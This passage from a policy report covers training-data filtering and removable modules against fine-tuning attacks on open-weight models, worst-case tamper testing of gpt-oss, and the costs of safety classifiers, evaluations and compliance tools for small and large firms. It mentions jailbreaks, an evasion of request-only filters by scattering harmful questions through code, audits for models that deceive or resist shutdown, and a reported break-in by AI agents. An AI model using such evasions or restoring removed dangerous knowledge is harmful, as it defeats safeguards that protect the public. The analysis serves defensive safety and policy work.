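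How much this weakens filtering depends on who finds the document. If an ordinary web search turns it up, the attacker could read it without the model, so the model adds little. It adds more if it can find, combine and explain papers that a beginner wouldn't understand. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than beginners do. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model might choose worse sources than an unfiltered one. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

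### Models with removable parts

A developer that filters training data has to choose one set of knowledge for everyone who uses the model. A university hospital may need a model with detailed knowledge of viruses, while the public version should have much less. The developer could train a separate model for each group, but every extra training run adds to the cost.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this. The team at AE Studio, an AI company, worked with researchers at Anthropic on a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of an otherwise ordinary model. Training on text about viruses always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete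 after training.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with only general knowledge and four that each added one subject. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five from one run and performed about as well. GRAM still closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

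The attack in these tests was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, around 600 times fewer than in that paper, and they expect that more data would partly restore the removed abilities, as it would in a filtered model. They also did not enlarge the attack as the models and their training data grew, which may explain some of the improvement they saw in larger models.

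GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when only half of the training data was labelled by subject. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through, so GRAM removed more knowledge. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general language skills help a model predict text on any subject. GRAM's tolerance for missing labels could help small labs, which can't pay experts to check millions of documents.

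GRAM helps an open-weight developer that wants to publish a restricted model and also sell access to a complete one. The developer could train once, delete the sensitive modules from the public copy and keep the full model on its own servers. A developer that wants only one version doesn't save anything on training, because a single filtered model also takes one run.

AE Studio reported in a press release that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had cited GRAM as a promising way to make open weights safer. But on its own research page, Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used the method in any production model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

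### Does filtering work for hacking skills?

Harmful knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge in hacking than in virology. A security team and a criminal may write identical programs to search a network for weak passwords. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely connected to beneficial ones.

GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on cybersecurity, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into computer systems, so the results don't settle this question. They did isolate Lisp, which shows that a developer can separate a rare programming language from the rest of a model, but a model without Lisp could still attack a system with Python code.

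OpenAI's experiments suggest that hacking depends more on general skill than on specialised knowledge. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises and let it search the web. Its score on professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Searching the web helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. If those are the main obstacles, removing books about hacking from the training data won't help much, and a model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably get better at hacking too.

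The low scores are out of date. Less than a year after that study, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Filtering may still remove some rare knowledge, such as details of particular industrial control systems, but there is no result for cyber skills comparable to the one for biology.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI modified the model to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues then used OpenAI's training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

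OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training.

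METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent points resolved. In the sixth, it requested clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders can see the test scores but can't check what score would have stopped the release.

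The test also had gaps. Wallace and colleagues didn't put the filtered biology documents back into the training data, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more dangerous. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded a biology startup that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. The startup could restore dangerous knowledge without meaning any harm, and its release would save an attacker most of the cost of retraining.

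Part of OpenAI's case for release was that other open models were already about as capable in biology. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the harm that one more model adds. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, a series of small increases in risk can lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also considering how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

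In October 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss's reported tests against tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do safety work that they don't describe.

### Who can afford these safeguards?

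The most durable safeguards are available only to developers that train a model from the beginning.

| Safeguard | When the developer adds it | Resistance in tests | Can a firm add it to someone else's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Often dozens of steps | Yes |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Usually after pretraining | At best several hundred steps in outside tests | Yes |
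| Filtering | Before pretraining | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, for biology | No |
| Removable modules | During pretraining | Similar to filtering against about 0.5 million tokens | No |

Filtering itself is cheap for a developer that pretrains its own models. In *Deep Ignorance*, the small language model that checked documents used 0.83% as much computation as training did. The full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips donated by a company. That is 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. If the cost scaled with the amount of text, filtering the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus, the Swiss open model, would cost about $157,000, less than 1% of its estimated $18 million training cost.

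These sums exclude the costs of staff and labelling. The checking model was trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, including some labelled by experts. But O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, so the next non-profit can build on it. The greater risk is that the filter misses something and the developer discovers this only after training, when it may have to pay for the whole training run again.

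A startup that fine-tunes an open model can't filter the data the model was first trained on. It can add refusals or unlearning, which may not last, or choose a model that someone else has filtered. The second option costs little if a good filtered model exists, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the protection would survive ordinary fine-tuning. But a filtered model doesn't suit a startup that designs vaccines and needs the biology that was filtered out. That startup could train the model on that material, but it would then have to keep the new weights private to preserve the safeguard.

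The cost of worst-case testing depends on the attacker a developer assumes. The attack on the filtered models needed about $70 of computing, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million. A small lab could afford the first test and learn something useful, but it couldn't rule out what a wealthy attacker might do. Public testing would help most with the more expensive tests, which also require skilled staff and good data that are hard to find.

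### How far is "infeasible" right?

Opponents of safety rules for open weights are right that developers can't promise a permanent safeguard. Developers should still filter dangerous biology out of their training data, because filtering is affordable and makes the knowledge harder to restore, at least in small models. Removing hacking skills durably may turn out to be infeasible, since nobody has shown how to do it without damaging ordinary programming ability.

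Lawmakers could require developers that pretrain capable models to filter specific kinds of knowledge out of their training data, and to report which attacks they tested and how much fine-tuning the model withstood. A firm that only adapts another developer's weights would need a different duty, such as checking whether its changes had restored anything the original developer removed.

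## Do cheaper safety techniques help entrants or incumbents more?

When a cheaper safety technique lowers a fixed cost, such as building a set of safety tests, entrants save more than incumbents relative to their revenue. When it lowers a variable cost, such as scanning each request, every firm saves about the same share of revenue, and the largest firms save the most money. Nobody appears to have directly measured how a cheaper safety technique changed the gap between AI startups and incumbents, so the best available evidence is the cost of particular techniques and a similar case in finance.

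### Two firms and two price cuts

Suppose an entrant has annual revenue of €2 million and an incumbent has €2 billion. Each pays a fixed compliance cost of €200,000 plus a variable cost of 0.5% of revenue. All these figures are invented. The percentages in the table are shares of revenue.

| | Entrant pays | Incumbent pays | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | €210,000 (10.5%) | €10.2 million (0.51%) | 9.99 |
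| Fixed cost halves | €110,000 (5.5%) | €10.1 million (0.505%) | 5.00 |
| Variable cost halves | €205,000 (10.25%) | €5.2 million (0.26%) | 9.99 |
| Variable cost halves for the incumbent only | €210,000 (10.5%) | €5.2 million (0.26%) | 10.24 |

Halving the fixed cost saves each firm €100,000, which matters far more to the entrant. Halving the variable cost saves the entrant €5,000 and the incumbent €5 million. If the incumbent cut its prices by 0.25%, the entrant could match the cut, because both firms saved the same share of revenue. But the incumbent could instead spend the €5 million on research that the entrant can't afford.

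### Who can use a new technique?

In the last row of the table, the incumbent has found a cheaper method and kept it private. Publishing the method would let others use it, but a paper helps an entrant less than finished software does, because someone still has to build a working system from it.

Some techniques also require the developer to control the service. A startup that runs a model on its own servers can put a filter in front of it, while a developer that publishes weights can only recommend one to the people who run the model.

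Other techniques need large-scale resources, such as millions of real conversations or a pretraining run. An entrant may still benefit from a technique it couldn't carry out itself, for example by downloading a model whose training data another developer has filtered.

| Technique | Main cost it lowers | What is public | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newest classifiers | Variable, in return for a higher fixed cost | The method | Companies that run a model and can read its internal calculations |
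| Open safety classifiers | Fixed | Trained models | Any company that runs an AI service |
| Evaluation software such as Inspect | Fixed | Code | Any developer |
| Automated alignment audits | Fixed for each model | Some tools | Any developer with access to a capable auditing model |
| Automated paperwork | Fixed | General chatbots and commercial products | Any firm, if someone checks the results |

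### When a cheaper test leads to a bigger bill

The entrant's savings also depend on what regulators do once compliance is cheap. Suppose a rule requires one safety test a year at €50,000, or 2.5% of the entrant's revenue, and a new tool cuts the price to €10,000. If the rule stays the same, the entrant's bill falls to 0.5% of revenue. But the regulator might decide that monthly tests are now affordable and require them. Twelve tests would cost €120,000 a year, or 6% of the entrant's revenue, compared with 0.006% of the incumbent's.

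The total cost of testing rises whenever the number of required tests grows by a larger factor than the price per test falls. Here the price fell to a fifth, but the number of tests rose twelvefold. If the incumbent had kept the new tool to itself, the entrant would have had to pay the old price for all twelve tests, a total of €600,000. The extra tests may well be worth it to the public, but the entrant would have been better off without the invention.

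A court case in Hamburg suggests how this could happen. LAION, a non-profit, published a list of web addresses for billions of images, which developers used to train image generators. Copyright owners can opt out of some automated uses of their work, but only in a "machine-readable" way. They usually did this with robots.txt, a short file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. As Ohm explains in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the trial court reasoned that a website's ordinary terms of service could also count, because language models can now read them.

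Checking robots.txt costs almost nothing. If a small lab had to use a language model to read the terms of 10 million websites, at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent each, the check would cost $10,000. LAION won the case on other grounds, and the ruling comes from a court of first instance, so the reasoning doesn't settle the law. The EU AI Act could have a similar effect, because its high-risk requirements take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes as techniques get cheaper.

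*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from LawAI, proposes controlling costs by delaying some duties until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The paper calls this condition an "automatability trigger". Its example is a law on exporting the weights of models that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the government found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per evaluation.

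This would spare a small developer from hiring biologists for every test. But the example caps the price of each evaluation, not the number a firm needs, so a company that released 12 models could still pay $120,000. The paper also acknowledges that dangerous models might arrive before the cheap test does, in which case the law would take effect too late.

### Filters that use the model's own calculations

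Large developers run classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers to detect harmful content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a version trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

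The newer version of the filter adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. This appears to be the latest figure Anthropic has published. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because the filter would cost the same while the model would cost less to run.

A "linear probe" needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses work the model has already done. As a model writes, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights it has learned and adds up the results to estimate how harmful the conversation is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need 8 billion operations, about 21,000 times as many.

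The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Outside testers spent 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious failure. The system reduced costs about 29-fold compared with the original design. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold is relative to an intermediate design that was more expensive than the original.

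An entrant can read how all this works, but it would have to build and test its own version. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for a cybersecurity consultant, 1,736 hours of testing would cost about $257,000. Suppose a company already has a filter that adds 23.7% to its computing bill and wants to replace it with one that adds 1%. Switching pays for itself within a year if:

annual computing bill × (23.7% − 1%) > cost of switching

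If testing were the only cost, the company would need a computing bill of more than $1.1 million a year to recover it in the first year. A startup with a $1 million bill would save $227,000, less than it spent on testing that year, while an incumbent with a $1 billion bill would save $227 million. The startup could test less or keep the same filter for several years, but building one would also take engineers' time. The technique replaces a variable cost with a fixed one, so it favours large firms even though Anthropic published it.

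Open weights help some entrants, because a startup that runs an open-weight model can read the model's activations and train a probe on them. A startup using a closed model through an API usually can't, so it depends on its supplier's filter and pays for that filter through the API price. Competition might lead suppliers to pass on some of the saving from cheaper filters.

Other published research makes the method easier to copy. Anthropic had already described a filter that needed only one extra layer's worth of computing, while using one of its smaller models as a separate filter added about 25%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, discusses using probes as a first check before a classifier that needs more computing.

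### Free safety classifiers

A startup can also download a finished classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. Small companies now publish their own too. In July 2026, Astroware released two classifiers based on Anthropic's published approach and Alibaba's Qwen models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller one, with 0.8 billion weights, did better on average than every other open classifier in its comparison. That classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

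These results are Astroware's own. Its benchmarks deliberately include difficult cases, so the 4.3% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on ordinary traffic. HaloGuard also reads only the user's request, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past such filters by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a block of code. Astroware therefore recommends combining HaloGuard with other safeguards. Still, a startup that uses HaloGuard doesn't have to create the 1.2 million examples used to train it.

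A free classifier can cost very little to run. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates $11.53 per million requests for a small version of Llama Guard on a rented graphics chip, and $2.77 for a simpler classifier on an ordinary processor. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) gives a figure of about $3 per million for another classifier.

The $11.53 estimate assumes that the chip is always busy, which is unlikely at a startup. It implies a rent of about $1 an hour, or roughly $730 a month. A startup that keeps the chip on all the time pays the full $730 even if it receives only a million requests a month, so part of what looks like a variable cost is fixed. A company with 60 million requests a month could run them through the same chip for about $12 per million.

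Even so, $730 a month is far less than the salary of an engineer who could build a classifier. A filter that runs on the startup's existing server would avoid most of the rent. Current open classifiers have 1 to 9 billion weights and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which tries to train smaller ones for this purpose.

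### Free tests and automated audits

A developer that wants to test a model needs software to send it questions, give it tools, record what it does and grade the results. *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does these jobs. UK AISI says other safety institutes and frontier developers have contributed to it. In June 2026 the institute also released its Engineering Playbook and more of the software behind its own tests.

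If Inspect saved a company three months of work by an employee paid €62,400 a year, the company would save €15,600. In the two-firm example, that is 0.8% of the entrant's revenue and a negligible share of the incumbent's. Inspect is the clearest example of a technique that narrows the gap between entrants and incumbents, because it lowers a fixed cost and anyone can use it.

The developer still has to pay for the test runs and for people who can interpret them. A short run can be cheap. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), a 520-prompt test of an automated defence cost $2 to $3. A test in which a model spends hours trying to break into a computer network uses many more tokens, and experts may have to build the network first. Free test questions can save a developer more than free software can. For instance, the public biology tests that O'Brien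 and colleagues used, together with the tests' datasets, cost over $200,000 to create.

Automated alignment auditing uses one AI model to test another. The auditing model invents situations in which the tested model might deceive a user or resist being switched off, and holds long conversations with it. Another model reads the transcripts and picks out the worrying ones for a person to check. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A person would take weeks to hold 100 such conversations. If each used 200,000 tokens at $5 per million tokens (invented figures), all 100 would cost $100.

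How much developers save this way is unknown. The cheap audit might miss problems that a skilled person would find, especially if the auditing model and the tested model have similar weaknesses. Incumbents have an advantage because they can use their best unreleased models as auditors. The LawAI paper recommends giving firms that work on automated compliance early access to restricted models. This could reduce the incumbents' advantage if those firms sold their tools to everyone.

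### Can AI do the paperwork?

Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that most regulations will impose no compliance burden. He expects cheap consultancies to offer automated compliance to startups as well as large companies. He argues that the EU AI Act mostly requires firms to summarise, document and assess, which language models do well.

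Ohm's prediction is narrower than it sounds, because he doesn't count changes to the product as compliance costs. A language model could draft most of the technical documentation for the software that ranks job applicants, but the company would still have to correct any bias in the ranking. He also accepts that AI can't replace a required board review or public consultation. The LawAI paper adds that AI can't remove the costs of physical security and waiting periods.

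The paperwork is still worth automating. If AI did half the work of the full-time compliance employee in Renda and colleagues' forecast, the company would save €31,200 a year, before the cost of the software and of checking its output.

Checking a compliance tool's output matters because a mistake could lead to a fine or an order to withdraw the product. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) warns that a tool does the most damage when it wrongly declares a system compliant, since nobody then looks for the problem. The paper's ideal tool would continuously monitor an AI system and repair any breach it found, which would require complete and current information about the system. A company with one product can gather this information more easily than a company with hundreds, but may not have a lawyer to notice the tool's mistakes.

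Small firms may not need expensive hardware for simpler checks. In *ReCon*, Negi (2026) tested whether open-weight models could compare an organisation's cybersecurity policies with official standards, and got "reasonably acceptable" agreement without a graphics chip. The result is encouraging for a first draft, but it doesn't show that a firm can do without an expert.

### What happened when brokers automated compliance

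The closest measured case comes from American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for their customers. In 2014, after several large frauds, regulators amended their rules to make brokers that held customers' money or securities prove that they kept enough capital and kept customers' assets separate from their own. *RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues) compares these brokers with others that didn't hold customers' assets and so didn't face the new requirement.

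The affected brokers bought servers and company-wide data systems. Their technology budgets rose by 24% and their profits fell by 14%. Among smaller brokers, budgets rose by 30% and profits fell by 24%, according to Collier in *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*. Acquisitions increased, and the market became more concentrated.

The new systems also helped brokers supervise their staff, and the likelihood of a complaint or misconduct incident fell by four percentage points. But at the smallest brokers, the avoided damages were less than a tenth of the increase in the technology budget.

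Charoenwong and colleagues studied a new duty that firms met with technology, rather than a fall in the cost of an existing duty. The small brokers might have lost even more doing the work by hand. The study is therefore weak evidence that cheaper techniques hurt entrants, but it does show that compliance technology can favour large firms when it is expensive to install. A new data system typically takes about a year to set up, so the comparison fits a custom-built safety classifier much better than a chatbot that drafts documents.

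### Would the gap narrow or widen?

There is a strong case that cheaper safety techniques narrow the gap between small and large firms, as long as the rules stay the same. Inspect, open classifiers and paperwork tools all reduce work that a small firm would otherwise have to pay for from much less revenue than a large firm has. Marino and Lane expect cheaper compliance to increase competition, although they don't measure any savings. Cheap tools also make costs easier to predict, which helps a startup that has to raise money before it sells anything. If regulators treated the use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance, as the LawAI paper suggests, a small firm could also spend less on legal advice. A regulatory sandbox can provide advice too, but only to the firms it admits.

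Those who expect the gap to widen can point out that incumbents usually have new techniques first, more traffic to test them on and more influence over technical standards. If a regulator requires everyone to use a leading company's method, competitors face a cost that company has already paid. Free tools don't fully solve this, because regulators may ask for more tests once everyone can run them. Even Ohm, who supports stronger regulation, warns that nearly free compliance could tempt lawmakers to write more complicated rules.

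Cheaper techniques are more likely to narrow the gap between entrants and incumbents in documentation and basic testing, because the tools are public and need little scale. Incumbents will probably get most of the savings on the most advanced safeguards. That matters less to ordinary startups for now, since the frontier laws don't cover them. It is much harder to predict whether regulators will raise the standard faster than costs fall.

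To find out, researchers would have to separate the effect of cheaper techniques from the effect of stricter rules. If c is the price of a test and n the number required each year, a firm's bill changes by:

(new c − old c) × old n + new c × (new n − old n)

In the earlier example, the cheaper test saves the entrant €40,000, but the stricter rule adds €110,000, so the entrant's bill rises by €70,000. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the new tool had made testing more expensive.

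Answering this question would require data on hours and spending by firm size, the date each firm adopted a tool, and what the rules required at the time. Comparing firms that use a tool with firms that don't wouldn't be enough, because well-run firms may adopt it first. A better test would look at a free tool that helps with only one duty and check whether small firms' costs for that duty fell more than their other compliance costs.

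Researchers should also count new products, since a survey of existing firms misses startups that never launched. In the EU, they could compare launches of high-risk products with those of similar products that the high-risk rules don't cover. They would need to start before December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin, to know what small firms were spending beforehand.
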